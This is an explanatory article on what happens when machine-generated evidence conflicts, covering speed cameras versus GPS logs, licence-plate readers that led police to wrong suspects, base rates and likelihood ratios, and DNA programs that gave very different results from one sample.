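# When machine-generated evidence contradicts other machine-generated evidence

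## What does it mean for one machine's evidence to contradict another's?

A roadside camera records a car at 74 km/h on a street with a 60 km/h limit. The car's data log gives its speed on that street as 57 km/h.

Both records are machine-generated evidence, meaning a reading, match, score or classification that a device or program produces and someone offers as proof of a fact. Courts, road agencies and universities act on such evidence from speed cameras, breath-alcohol testers, licence-plate readers, DNA-interpretation software and detectors of AI-written text. As these systems spread, two of them more often produce evidence about the same fact, and their outputs sometimes conflict. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the law professor Andrea Roth pointed to rival expert systems that had reached different "opinions" on the same scientific evidence.

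The term "machine-generated evidence" has no precise boundary. Roth defines a machine broadly, as an artificial apparatus designed to perform a task, and sets apart machines that merely carry a person's words, such as e-mail servers. In 2025 the committee that drafts the US federal rules of evidence published a proposed rule on "machine-generated evidence". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, objected that the term, taken literally, covers any computer printout. One version of the proposal, reproduced in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, exempted "basic scientific instruments". Most commentators nevertheless thought the term overbroad, as the committee's chair, Jesse Furman (2026), recorded in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The committee's redraft instead covers "artificial intelligence", meaning systems that make predictions, recommendations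 or decisions, and would probably exclude a plain radar reading. The broad term is more useful for studying conflicts, because the evidence that contradicts a complicated machine often comes from a simple instrument.

A machine may report a measurement, an identification or a classification. A measurement gives a quantity, such as speed, and comes with a tolerance, so if two devices are each accurate to within 3 km/h, readings of 57 and 59 km/h agree. An identification links a trace to a source, for example the characters in a photograph to a registered plate, or a DNA mixture to a contributor. A classification puts something into a category, such as "phone in hand" or "text written by AI", and somebody had to decide where the category begins.

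These outputs differ in how far a person can retrace them. *Robot Testimony?* (Silverman, Arnold and Gless, 2024) distinguishes raw data (individual sensor values), measurement data, which an algorithm computes from those values, and evaluative data, which is the system's own assessment of a situation. A car's speed is measurement data. The car averages the values from rotation sensors on its four wheels, and an expert with the sensor values and the algorithm could repeat the calculation. A drowsiness alert is evaluative data. The system monitors steering, posture and eyelids, compares them with its training data and issues an alert when they reach a threshold, but it does not keep all the measurements behind the alert. If its training data came from people whose eyes droop only when they are tired, it will also flag a rested driver whose eyes always droop.

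The difference matters when someone disputes the result. A driver who contests a radar reading can, in principle, examine the whole series of frequency and speed values, and a court can ask for a second dataset from an independent method, such as a video that might show a parked trailer reflecting the signal. A driver who contests a drowsiness alert has far less to examine. Some identifications are easy to check, such as a plate number that anyone can compare with the photograph, but almost nobody can check a DNA mixture by eye.

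### Four sources of conflict

Two outputs can conflict for any of four reasons:

1. The machines observed different moments or objects. The camera measured the car as it passed the pole, and the log entry dates from four seconds later, after the driver had braked.
2. The machines received different input. One AI-text detector processed a whole essay and the other only its introduction.
3. The machines applied different models or thresholds to the same input. Two programs take in the same DNA data, and one counts a faint signal as real where the other discards it as noise.
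4. One record is faulty, or someone altered or fabricated it. A radar unit has drifted out of calibration, or the car's owner has edited the log.

Only some of these are true contradictions. Two outputs contradict each other when they cannot both be true, which requires that they concern the same object, moment and question. A car can do 74 km/h at the pole and 57 km/h four seconds later. The camera and the log in the opening case may both be right for this reason, and someone would have to compare their clocks to find out.

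Two machines can contradict each other even when both work as intended, if their inputs differ. On some English motorways and A-roads, the speed limit varies with traffic, electronic signs display it, and cameras enforce it. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* describes a delay of around ten seconds between the signs and the cameras, so a driver might pass a sign showing 60 mph while the camera still applied the earlier limit of 40. The camera could measure the car's speed correctly and still report an offence that had not occurred, because it compared that speed with an out-of-date limit. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* (2025), the transport minister Simon Lightwood said the problem came to light after somebody challenged a speeding offence on the M5, and that it had caused about 2,650 wrong activations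 since 2021, out of roughly 6 million on the affected cameras. That is about 0.04%, counting only errors with this one cause. *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025), from the road operator National Highways, describes a data check to stop wrongful prosecutions.

Machines given the same input may differ in their analysis or only in their thresholds. Suppose two detectors both give an essay a score of 0.72 for being AI-written, but one reports a detection at 0.70 and above and the other at 0.80 and above. The student sees one accusation and one clearance, even though the scores are identical, because somebody chose different cutoffs beforehand. In other cases the analyses themselves differ. According to a seminar notice from the Santa Fe Institute, two algorithms in a homicide case reached diametrically opposed results from identical DNA mixture data. Two such results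 cannot both be right about how strongly the data point to the suspect, and matching up clocks or samples will not reconcile them.

A faulty or false record also produces a true contradiction. In principle, this is easy to resolve by discarding the bad record, but it can be hard to show that a known flaw affected the disputed reading. Roth's *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* describes how a software expert reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol tester that several US states use, and documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he believed could affect a reading. The reviewing court ordered future changes to the program but did not exclude the result, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had caused a false reading in that case.

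Some apparent conflicts are between a record from one machine and the absence of a record from another. Silverman, Arnold and Gless point out that a drowsiness system normally stores data only when it issues an alert. An empty log is weak evidence that the driver was awake, because the system may have found no signs of fatigue, found signs that fell just short of the alert threshold, or been switched off.

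### Thresholds, errors and base rates

A threshold is the score or signal level at which a system reports a detection or counts a signal as real. Any threshold leaves some errors, which can be false positives (detecting something that isn't there) or false negatives (missing something that is). Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Choosing a threshold is therefore partly a choice about who bears the errors, and it is often made by the vendor (the company that makes, sells or operates the system).

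How often a detection is wrong also depends on a factor outside the machine, the base rate, which is the share of examined cases in which the target is actually present. A hypothetical camera looks for drivers holding phones. It detects 90% of the drivers who are holding one and wrongly flags 1% of those who are not. Of 10,000 passing drivers, 100 are holding a phone.

| | Phone in hand | No phone in hand | Total |
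|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| No detection | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The camera is right about 9,891 of the 10,000 vehicles, an accuracy of 98.9%, but 99 of its 189 detections, or 52%, are wrong. The 1% error rate applies to the 9,900 drivers not holding a phone, so it produces 99 false detections, more than the 90 offenders the camera catches. On a road where 1,000 of 10,000 drivers hold a phone, the same camera would produce 900 correct detections and 90 false ones, so only 9% would be wrong. An error rate from validation, which means testing a system on cases with known answers, therefore does not show how many of the system's detections on a given road are wrong.

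Real programmes also work at low base rates. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives figures for the Australian state's phone and seatbelt cameras in 2024. The AI made 208.4 million assessments and passed 2.7 million to human reviewers at the vendor. They sent about 137,000 on to the state revenue office, which issued about 114,000 fines. Roughly 95% of what the AI flagged therefore went no further than the vendor's reviewers. These flags should not all be counted as errors, since the AI's job is to filter out images that are unlikely to show an offence, and the Queensland Audit Office explains that the large volume of human review allows more checking while the AI's accuracy improves. The figures also have limits, as one vehicle can account for two assessments, the fines include some that the state later withdrew, and the totals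 do not show how many offences the AI missed. Still, a flag from such a system is far from proof of an offence, and it becomes evidence mainly through human review.

The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of a piece of evidence separately from the base rate. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

LR = P(evidence | hypothesis 1) / P(evidence | hypothesis 2)

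For the invented camera, a detection has a probability of 0.90 if the driver is holding a phone and 0.01 if not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 90. Multiplying the odds before the detection by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds start at 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99, and end at 90 to 99, a probability of about 48%. So evidence that is 90 times more likely if the driver is guilty can still leave guilt slightly less likely than innocence. DNA programs commonly report their results as likelihood ratios, and Silverman, Arnold and Gless note that Swiss and German courts ask experts for something similar. Combining the ratios from two conflicting machines is harder, because they can be multiplied together only if the machines' errors are independent.

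### From output to finding

A court must admit a machine's output before weighing it. Admissibility is whether a decision-maker may consider an item of evidence at all, and weight is how much the item counts once admitted. Furman reports that many US courts had treated the reliability requirements for expert testimony as matters of weight rather than admissibility, which led to an amendment of the rule in 2023. When two outputs conflict, a court may exclude one of them, or admit both and decide how much weight to give each.

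Authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Roth describes the American requirement as minimal. It also doesn't establish accuracy, so a printout from a miscalibrated radar gun can be authentic even if the speed on it is wrong. The chain of custody, the documented history of who or what held a piece of evidence and of everything done to it, helps to show that nobody has tampered with a record, but it doesn't show whether the original reading was correct.

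The burden of proof is the duty to prove a fact to a set standard, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A decision-maker can therefore decide a case even when nobody can explain why two machines contradict each other. If the camera and the car's log are equally credible and the prosecution has the burden, the driver wins, and the court doesn't have to establish which machine was wrong.

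The amount of doubt a court will tolerate depends on the type of case. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. American civil cases usually require only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a claim is more likely true than not. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), an overtime pay dispute, that this standard lets both sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion". An intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, applies in a few settings, such as when the government tries to take away a person's citizenship. If the invented camera's detection were the only evidence, it would meet the preponderance standard on the road with many phone users (91%) but not on the road with few (48%). Most lawyers would still hesitate to call even the 91% detection proof beyond reasonable doubt, although courts rarely put a number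 on that phrase.

Administrative fines have no single standard of proof. Speeding is a criminal offence in England, so a contested case must meet the criminal standard even when little money is at stake, whereas many American jurisdictions treat camera tickets as civil penalties and require less proof. The Supreme Court's opinion cites a 1914 case in which the preponderance standard governed a suit for a civil penalty under immigration law. Universities set their own rules for misconduct panels, commonly requiring only that the misconduct be more likely than not, though some require clear and convincing evidence. A student accused on the strength of a detector's score therefore usually gets less benefit of the doubt than a driver in an English court, although losing a university place can do far more harm than a speeding fine.

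## What happened when drivers answered a camera or radar with their own devices?

On 4 July 2007, a motorcycle officer in Petaluma, California, pointed a radar gun at a Toyota Celica on Lakeville Highway and got a reading of 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver, 17-year-old Shaun Malone, had a GPS tracker in the car. His mother and his stepfather, retired sheriff's lieutenant Roger Rude, had installed it to monitor his driving, and its log showed 45 mph at almost the same place. The family fought the ticket for more than two years. Slashdot's *Radar Beats GPS In Court* (2009) calls it the longest court battle over a speeding ticket in Sonoma County's history.

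The tracker, a model designed for trucking and rental fleets, sent a signal every 30 seconds that recorded the car's position and speed. According to an October 2007 Associated Press story, the log showed Malone driving at the speed limit within 100 feet of the spot where the officer clocked him. Rude argued that the radar gun was badly calibrated or had picked up a different car that was speeding. John Edwards, a police lieutenant, replied that a driver can speed up and slow down between GPS readings.

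A judge first found Malone guilty in November 2007 and ordered him to pay $190. Gizmodo's *GPS vs. Radar Speed Challenge Update* reported that he lost largely because neither side could establish exactly where the radar had clocked the car and where the tracker had logged 45 mph. Without those two positions, nobody could show that the readings contradicted each other.

Malone appealed. The police relied on Stephen Heppe, a GPS expert whose written report had helped to convict Malone initially. Heppe testified in 2008 that the tracker was accurate to within a couple of metres in position and 1 mph in speed, and that its speeds were instantaneous values, not averages over a distance. His testimony helped the prosecution more than the defence, because an accurate log fixes where the car was and when. The log showed the car stopped at a traffic light at Frates Road and, 30 seconds later, doing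 45 mph further down the highway. The court commissioner, Carla Bonilla, put the distance between those two points at 1,980 feet. She ruled in 2009 that this confirmed the speeding, as Johnson reported for Petaluma's *Argus-Courier*. According to the account on Slashdot, she also noted that neither side had challenged the accuracy of the GPS data; they disagreed about how to interpret it.

### How fast must the car have gone?

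The commissioner's reasoning is easy to check. A speed of 45 mph is 66 feet per second, and the car's average speed between the two log entries was

1,980 ft / 30 s = 66 ft/s = 45 mph

So the car's average speed was exactly the 45 mph limit. Since the car started from rest and spent its first few seconds below the limit, it must have exceeded it later.

The log also sets a minimum for the car's top speed. The driver who needs the lowest peak pulls away the instant the tracker records the stop, accelerates as hard as the car allows, holds a steady speed V, and brakes to 45 mph at the last possible moment. For that driver, the distance covered in 30 seconds is

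distance = 30V − V²/(2a) − (V − 66)²/(2b)

where a is the rate of acceleration and b the rate of braking. The first term is the distance the car would cover at speed V for the whole 30 seconds. The other two subtract the ground it loses while speeding up and slowing down. Take an acceleration of 9 feet per second squared, which gets a car from 0 to 60 mph in just under ten seconds, and firm braking at 15 feet per second squared. Setting the distance to 1,980 feet then gives a V of about 77 feet per second, or between 52 and 53 mph. The braking rate barely matters, since even a car that could shed speed instantly would need to reach 52 mph.

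The other assumptions affect the result more. A *Press Democrat* report that readers quoted in the Slashdot discussion gave Heppe's distance as 2,040 feet, not 1,980. Malone's car may have accelerated more slowly, and the light may have stayed red for a few seconds after the first log entry. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lowest possible peak speed |
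|---|---:|
| 1,980 feet, acceleration of 9 ft/s², immediate start | 52–53 mph |
| Distance of 2,040 feet | 54–55 mph |
| Acceleration of 6 ft/s² | 60 mph |
| Car pulls away 3 seconds after the first log entry | 62 mph |

The log therefore proves that Malone exceeded the limit by at least about 7 mph. The radar reading is the only evidence that he reached 62 mph, and the log neither proves that speed nor counts against it. A driver who accelerated to 62 mph in ten seconds, held that speed for seven or eight seconds, braked, and covered the rest of the distance at 45 mph would have left the same two log entries.

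The radar reading and the log entry could both be right, even though only 100 feet separated them. Slowing from 62 to 45 mph in that distance takes about 1.3 seconds of braking at 20 feet per second squared, or 0.6 g. An ordinary car can brake that hard on a dry road, and a teenager who has just seen a police motorcycle has a reason to do so. Heppe testified that Malone could easily have slowed down in that distance.

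### Two makers, two victories

Each manufacturer told the public that its own product had won. In December 2007, after the first ruling, the radar gun's maker, Decatur Electronics, issued a press release titled *Radar Wins Speed Test Against GPS*, and Police Magazine ran much of its text. In it, a Decatur engineer said that radar measures speed directly, while GPS calculates it from two separate positions. His description of GPS doesn't match Heppe's account of the tracker. Many GPS receivers calculate speed from the Doppler shift of the satellite signals, the same effect that police radar uses.

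In July 2008 Rocky Mountain Tracking, which supplied the GPS unit, publicized the case. Really Rocket Science's *GPS Beats Speeding Ticket* reproduced the company's publicity, which presented Heppe's testimony as proof of the device's accuracy. HotHardware's *Speeding* relied on the company's press release to report that the court had found Malone innocent, and later published a correction because the trial was still going on. Techdirt's *GPS Data Used To Disprove Radar Gun In Speeding Trial* reported that the ticket had been dismissed, and Gizmodo's *GPS Vs. Radar Gun Battle Appealed* announced "GPS Wins!" in its headline, although Bonilla had not yet ruled.

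The police also claimed more than Bonilla's ruling supported. Dan Fish, speaking for the department, told Johnson that the ruling showed radar to be very accurate and GPS to be less so. Sergeant Ken Savano said that other agencies would no longer have to fight cases in which drivers used GPS to cast doubt on radar. But Bonilla had not ranked the two technologies, and she had relied on the GPS log in her decision. A traffic commissioner's ruling also does not bind other courts. Savano's department had nonetheless spent more than $15,000 defending a $190 fine because it feared a damaging precedent.

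### Sampling intervals and clocks

Malone's log was accurate at each entry but recorded nothing during the 30 seconds in between. The length of that gap, the sampling interval, determines how much speeding a log can miss. If two successive entries both read 45 mph, a driver with the acceleration and braking rates used above could gain at most about 3.8 mph for every second of the interval and still be back at 45 by the next entry. A log with one entry per second can therefore miss an increase of less than 4 mph. With five seconds between entries, the car could reach 64 mph without the recorded speeds showing it.

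Recorded positions close much of this gap. The five-second burst to 64 mph would carry the car about 70 feet further than steady driving at 45 mph, and a receiver accurate to a couple of metres would detect the difference. A driver who uses a log as a defence should therefore check the average speed between entries as well as the recorded speeds. Rude relied on the recorded speed of 45 mph, but his stepson was convicted on the basis of the positions in the same log.

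Clock errors can produce a conflict even when both devices measure speed perfectly. A car at 62 mph covers 91 feet every second. If a speed camera's clock and the car's clock differ by two seconds, readings with the same timestamp come from points about 180 feet apart, and a driver can brake from 62 to 45 mph in less distance than that. The uncertainty is much larger when a handwritten ticket gives the time only to the nearest minute, because a car at 45 mph travels 3,960 feet in a minute, twice the length of the disputed stretch in Petaluma.

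GPS receivers get the time from satellites, so a tracker's clock is usually accurate. But the logged times may be off if the log records when a server received each message rather than when the tracker took the measurement. Edwards raised a similar issue when he asked whether the tracker's delay was a couple of seconds or 30. An investigator can often align two records by finding an event that appears in both. After a roadside stop, for example, the driver's log should show the car coming to rest, and the investigator can count back from there to the radar reading, though only as precisely as the sampling interval allows.

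A phone can sample far more often than Malone's tracker did. Fortune's *Can Google MyTracks get you out of a speeding ticket* (2011) reports that an officer stopped Sahas Katta and accused him of driving 40 mph in a 25 mph school zone. Katta found that an app on his phone had been recording his position and had logged no speed above 26 mph. He collected press articles about the Sonoma County dispute to support his case. If the log has an entry every second or two, the 14 mph gap is hard to explain by late braking, so a court would have to consider seriously whether the officer's figure was wrong or came from another car.

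### A tracker that won in England

Peter Marrable, a van driver in England, did better than Malone. As BSB Solicitors' *Speeding and GPS* recounts, the police accused him of driving at 72 mph through a temporary 50 mph limit. They had measured his speed with a TruCam, a handheld laser device, and produced evidence that it was approved, calibrated and working correctly. Marrable produced GPS tracker data from his company vehicle showing 53 to 54 mph. The magistrates decided that the tracker cast enough doubt on the alleged speed and did not convict him. The prosecution appealed, and in 2020 the High Court found in Marrable's favour, according to a post on the MoneySavingExpert forum.

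Marrable's acquittal is a little odd, because the tracker's 53 mph was also over the limit, so taken at face value the two devices disagreed only about how much Marrable was speeding. The magistrates could still reasonably acquit if they allowed the tracker an error of a few miles per hour, or if the conflict left them unsure of either figure. In Malone's case, by contrast, the log itself was inconsistent with the car having kept to the limit.

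Marrable could use his tracker because of *Cracknell v Willis*, a drink-driving case from 1987. An earlier decision had held that a driver could challenge a breath-testing machine only with direct evidence of a malfunction, and that evidence of how little he had drunk was inadmissible. The court in *Cracknell* rejected this because very few drivers can get direct evidence of a fault in a police machine, and the rule would make the machine practically infallible. It gave the example of a teetotal bishop who fails a breath test after dining with two other bishops. He should be able to call them to testify that he drank nothing, and the magistrates may then infer that the machine was wrong. A GPS log likewise doesn't show what might have gone wrong inside the TruCam, but magistrates who find the log credible can conclude that something did. BSB Solicitors caution that courts must consider such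 logs but need not accept every one.

Other drivers have won without a device of their own by challenging the camera or radar used against them. In November 2025, a court in Albany, Oregon, dismissed two school-zone speed-camera tickets because the city could not prove that the cameras were working properly (Hering, 2025, *Couple win dismissal of NA speeding tickets*). That same month, Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal ruled in *R. v. Bijl*, a case about differing antenna frequencies in a police radar unit. Law360 Canada's *Speeding ticket victory in Saskatchewan Court of Appeal* explains that the lower-court judge had asked whether the driver's acquittal was reasonable, when she should have asked whether the court needed expert evidence to decide if the frequencies mattered.

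Official approval offers only limited reassurance on such points. Jervis (2026), in *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined*, reports that the UK Home Office revoked its approval of the HADECS3X speed-camera model in November 2026, after drivers had received wrongful fines. Until then, a driver whose own log disagreed with one of these cameras would have been challenging a government-approved device.

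### When the accusation comes from a plate reader

A speed camera measures what the driver is accused of, but a plate reader records only that a vehicle passed a certain point at a certain time, and anything more has to be inferred.

On 22 September 2025 somebody stole a package worth $25 or less from a doorstep in Bow Mar, a small town near Denver. The town has plate readers from Flock, whose AI-based cameras many American police forces use. The readers recorded a green Rivian, an electric truck, driving through Bow Mar between 11:52 a.m. and 12:09 p.m. Five days later Sergeant Jamie Milliman went to the home of the truck's owner, Chrisanna Elser, and accused her of the theft. He told her he also had doorbell video of her taking the package and was "one hundred percent" certain. The Colorado Sun reported from a recording of the conversation that Elser asked to see the video and Milliman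 refused. When she offered him footage from her truck's cameras, he told her she could take it to court, and he left her with a summons.

Over the following days, Elser assembled a file. It included the truck's GPS records and footage from its cameras, which showed it driving through Bow Mar twice without stopping. Her phone's location history covered the rest of the day. She had been on her way to a tailor, more than a quarter of a mile from the theft, and the tailor's security cameras had filmed her going in and coming out. She sent everything to the police chief on 11 October, and four days later he wrote back that the department had voided the summons.

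The plate readers and the truck's own cameras agreed that the truck had been in Bow Mar. Milliman's error was to infer that Elser had stopped near the house, got out, and was the woman in the doorbell video. The chief told The Colorado Sun that the police "can't see people inside the car". The video didn't establish that she was the thief either. Elser later found it online and told CBS News that the thief had a roughly similar silhouette but looked much younger, and never got into a truck (*Flock cameras lead Colorado police to wrong suspect*).

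The plate-reader record was weak evidence even of opportunity. Milliman told Elser that she had driven through the town about 20 times in the past month, as an example of how much the cameras recorded. A truck that passes through that often has a good chance of being there on the day of any theft, whether or not its driver is the thief, which keeps the likelihood ratio low. A precise time for the theft, falling within her 17 minutes in town, would have raised the ratio, but it would also have raised it for every other driver in Bow Mar at that time.

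Elser's evidence was strong partly because it came from several independent sources. A sceptical officer could have wondered whether she had edited the truck's video, which hashes and digital signatures are meant to check, but she had no control over the tailor's cameras. The tailor's images also provided evidence of who was in the truck, while the truck's footage showed only where it went.

The town's administrator later defended the summons, saying that the officer had held a reasonable belief based on the information available at the time and that the evidence clearing Elser had arrived about two weeks later. The evidence did enter the file then, but Elser had offered the truck's footage on her doorstep before Milliman handed her the summons. 404 Media's *Cop Used Flock to Wrongfully Accuse a Woman Then Refused to Look* describes body-camera footage in which Milliman yelled at her over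 the phone when she told him she had evidence that cleared her. According to The Colorado Sun, the town said it would discipline him but didn't say how.

In a San Diego case, the police already had the record that might have cleared the suspect. In November 2025 officers were looking for a red Alfa Romeo with tinted windows after an attempted carjacking at gunpoint in the Golden Hill neighbourhood. They had no full or partial plate number. They searched the city's Flock cameras, got a hit on the car's make and model, and arrested Hugo Parra, a passenger in a friend's Alfa Romeo. A witness had also picked him out in a kerbside lineup, according to Marx and Hargrove (2026) in *A Flock license plate reader linked a San Diego man to a violent crime*. Parra spent nearly a month in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. He and the driver, Ariel Beltran, have since sued the city, Coffey (2026)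 reported at the end of August in *Two men sue the City of San Diego over alleged wrongful arrest*.

Their lawyer, Alex Coolman, argues that the hit showed that the Alfa Romeo could not have been the car the police wanted. He says the camera recorded it before any police pursuit began, and that Parra was five miles from Golden Hill at the time of the crime. The police and the city attorney's office declined to comment. If Coolman is right about the times and places, the officers used the hit as proof of guilt without checking its timestamp.

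His argument depends on the same arithmetic as Malone's case. Driving five miles takes five minutes at 60 mph and ten minutes at 30 mph, so the hit clears Parra only if the time between it and the crime was too short for the drive. Showing this requires the camera's clock and the recorded time of the crime to be accurate to within a minute or two. An independent record could settle any doubt about the clocks. According to Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026), Coolman argues that the police could have checked Parra's story against the location data from his phone.

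## Why can two DNA programs reach very different results from the same sample?

Two DNA programs can reach different results from the same sample because the laboratory gave them different parts of the data, or because they model the same data differently. When a camera and a car's log disagree, an investigator can compare their times and positions. That kind of cross-check isn't available for the two DNA programs, because both may be working from a single laboratory run.

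These programs calculate how strongly a DNA profile supports the claim that a particular person contributed to it, a method called probabilistic genotyping. Laboratories need them mainly for mixtures of several people's DNA, which are hard to interpret by hand. The two most widely used in the United States are STRmix, developed by forensic institutes in New Zealand and Australia, and TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. A third program, EuroForMix, is open-source.

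### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

A forensic laboratory examines about 20 places in the genome, called loci, where a short piece of DNA repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person, and each version is called an allele. Everyone has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent. A person with 12 repeats on one chromosome and 15 on the other has the genotype 12,15. The laboratory copies these stretches many times, attaches fluorescent tags, and sorts the copies by length. Each allele appears as a peak on the resulting chart, and the peak's height, measured in relative fluorescence units (rfu), roughly reflects how much of that DNA was present.

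One person's DNA gives one or two peaks per locus, and a mixture from two people gives up to four. If one person left much more DNA than the other, the tall peaks probably belong to the first and the short ones to the second. Small amounts of DNA make this inference unreliable. An allele can fail to appear (drop-out), or a peak can appear that belongs to no contributor (drop-in). Copying errors also sometimes produce a small extra peak next to a real one, called stutter, which looks much like an allele from a minor contributor.

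Most laboratories discard every peak below an analytical threshold to keep out noise. Costa, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence*, explain that there is no standard rule for setting this threshold, so each laboratory chooses its own by weighing the risk of losing alleles against the risk of mistaking noise for DNA.

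The analyst then tells the program how many people to assume. STRmix and TrueAllele search through possible combinations of genotypes, together with each person's share of the DNA and how badly it has degraded, and calculate how well each combination would explain the peaks. The search is partly random and concentrates on combinations that fit well. The result is a likelihood ratio, P(E | H1) / P(E | H2), where E is the profile, H1 is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed, and H2 is the hypothesis that an unknown, unrelated person did so instead. Each of the two probabilities is a sum over all the candidate combinations of genotypes, G:

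P(E | H) = sum of P(E | G) × P(G | H)

The first factor measures how well a combination explains the peaks, and the second measures how probable that combination is under the hypothesis. Under H1, the second factor is zero for every combination that leaves out the suspect's genotype. Under H2, it depends on how common the alleles are in the population.

An invented locus shows how much one small peak can matter. A sample contains plenty of DNA from a victim with the genotype 12,15 and a trace from one other person. The suspect's genotype is 13,16. The sample has the victim's two tall peaks and one small peak at 17, with a height of 35 rfu. In this example, each of the second person's alleles has a 50% chance of dropping out, and a stray peak appears at 17 in one sample in 1,000. In the population, 10% of alleles are 17s, and 30% are 12s or 15s, which the victim's peaks would hide.

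With a threshold of 40 rfu, the laboratory discards the small peak. If the suspect contributed, both his alleles dropped out, and the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If someone else contributed, each of that person's alleles was either hidden (0.3) or dropped out (0.7 × 0.5). The probability is therefore 0.65 for each allele and 0.42 for both.

With a threshold of 30 rfu, the program counts the peak at 17. The suspect has no 17, so H1 now requires both his alleles to drop out and a stray peak to appear. Under H2, the unknown person may simply have a 17. The chance that at least one of that person's alleles shows up as a 17 and neither shows up elsewhere is 0.70² − 0.65² = 0.0675.

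| Threshold | P(E), suspect contributed | P(E), someone else did | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 rfu | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| 30 rfu | 0.00025 | 0.0675 | 0.0037, or 1 in 270 |

A single peak has turned nearly neutral evidence into 270 to 1 against the suspect having contributed. The lower threshold gives the better answer if the peak is real, but it may wrongly exclude the person who left the DNA if the peak is noise. Real programs also use peak heights, and a lower threshold reduces the chance of drop-out, which the example keeps fixed. The programs multiply the ratios for all the loci, so a few such peaks can change the combined ratio by a factor of thousands or millions.

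### Twenty-four to one, or over a million to one

In a federal case in California, a man accused of drug possession asked for DNA tests on two drug packages. One was a plastic bag with a faint DNA mixture that analysts took to come from two people. STRmix gave 24 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis that he had not contributed to the mixture. TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million to 1 in favour of the same hypothesis, depending on which population's allele frequencies it used. Thompson published both results in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023) and tried to trace the difference locus by locus. Thompson had advised the prosecution, which wanted the court to exclude the DNA evidence. The court held a hearing but never ruled, because the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge and the defendant accepted a plea agreement.

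Both programs' results favored the defendant and differed only in strength, but that difference can still decide a case. Suppose the other evidence put the odds at 100 to 1 that his DNA was on the bag. A result of 24 to 1 against would reduce those odds to about 4 to 1, while a result of 1.2 million to 1 against would make the odds 12,000 to 1 that his DNA was not there. A court could not multiply the two results together, because both came from the same DNA data.

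TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, answered Thompson with two co-authors from outside his company. Perlin, Butt and Wilson, in *Commentary on: Thompson WC* (2024), argue that the programs differed because they received different amounts of data. TrueAllele used 210 peaks, ten at each of 21 loci. The laboratory that ran STRmix applied a threshold of 40 rfu, which left 24 peaks at 14 loci. To test the explanation, they reran STRmix at thresholds from 0 to 90 rfu. Cybergenetics' *All mixed up*, a conference poster, lists all ten results as logarithms, which convert to these odds:

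| Threshold (rfu) | Peaks | Odds against the defendant having contributed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 to 1 |
| 80 | 13 | 4.7 to 1 |
| 70 | 14 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 60 | 16 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 50 | 21 | 11 to 1 |
| 40 | 24 | 14 to 1 |
| 30 | 29 | 740 to 1 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million to 1 |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million to 1 |
| 0 | 210 | likelihood ratio of zero |

The figure at 40 rfu is a best estimate, whereas the 24 to 1 figure in the case was the extreme end of STRmix's uncertainty range, which the rerun reproduced.

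Cybergenetics sells a rival to STRmix, but the table supports the company's main point. At 10 rfu, STRmix came within a factor of about four of TrueAllele's 1.2 million to 1. Perlin and his co-authors also write that more data yielded more information, but the strength of the evidence doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls. It dips slightly between 80 and 70 rfu, and drops by a factor of six between 20 and 10. In their letter, they call the result at 20 rfu the strongest, but at 0 rfu STRmix returned a ratio of zero, which means that the defendant could not have contributed to the sample if the result is correct.

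Two people can have at most four different alleles at a locus, or 84 across 21 loci, so at least 126 of the 210 peaks must be noise, stutter or other artefacts. TrueAllele handles these with a model of background noise. STRmix came close to TrueAllele's answer with only 54 peaks. Most of the change came before that point, when lowering the threshold from 30 to 20 rfu added nine peaks and made the result about 41,000 times stronger. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a few very faint peaks were DNA.

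TrueAllele's results varied too. Cybergenetics lists three runs, each comparing the defendant with both of the program's inferred contributors. The odds against him range from about 9,000 to 1 up to 4 billion to 1, and their average on a logarithmic scale is about 2 million to 1.

### Should an analyst try several thresholds?

Thompson attributes the gap to the threshold and also to the programs' modelling methods, their estimates of each person's share of the DNA, and what he calls an ad hoc procedure in TrueAllele for assigning ratios at some loci. Perlin and his co-authors reply that a validation study supports the procedure. Thompson argues that the results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions". He recommends that analysts who use STRmix on faint samples repeat the analysis at several thresholds and report any large differences.

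Kalafut, Curran and colleagues reject this advice in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023). One of the four, John Buckleton, is a developer of STRmix. They point out that a laboratory sets its threshold when it validates its equipment, long before any particular case, and argue that rerunning the program gives an analyst a range of answers with no way to tell which is best. Rerunning also tempts the analyst to choose a convenient result. Using a comparison from the forensic scientist Charles Berger, they say that two conflicting weather forecasts show only that forecasts can differ, whereas it would be useful to know that one forecaster has been right 90% of the time and the other 50%.

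They did rerun STRmix at 25 rfu, as an academic exercise. Assuming two contributors, the result was about 125,000 to 1 against the defendant having contributed, which falls between Cybergenetics' figures for 30 and 20 rfu. So researchers on both sides of a commercial rivalry found that the same program gives a far stronger exclusion at a lower threshold. Faint peaks at two loci that didn't fit the defendant together accounted for a factor of nearly 1,500.

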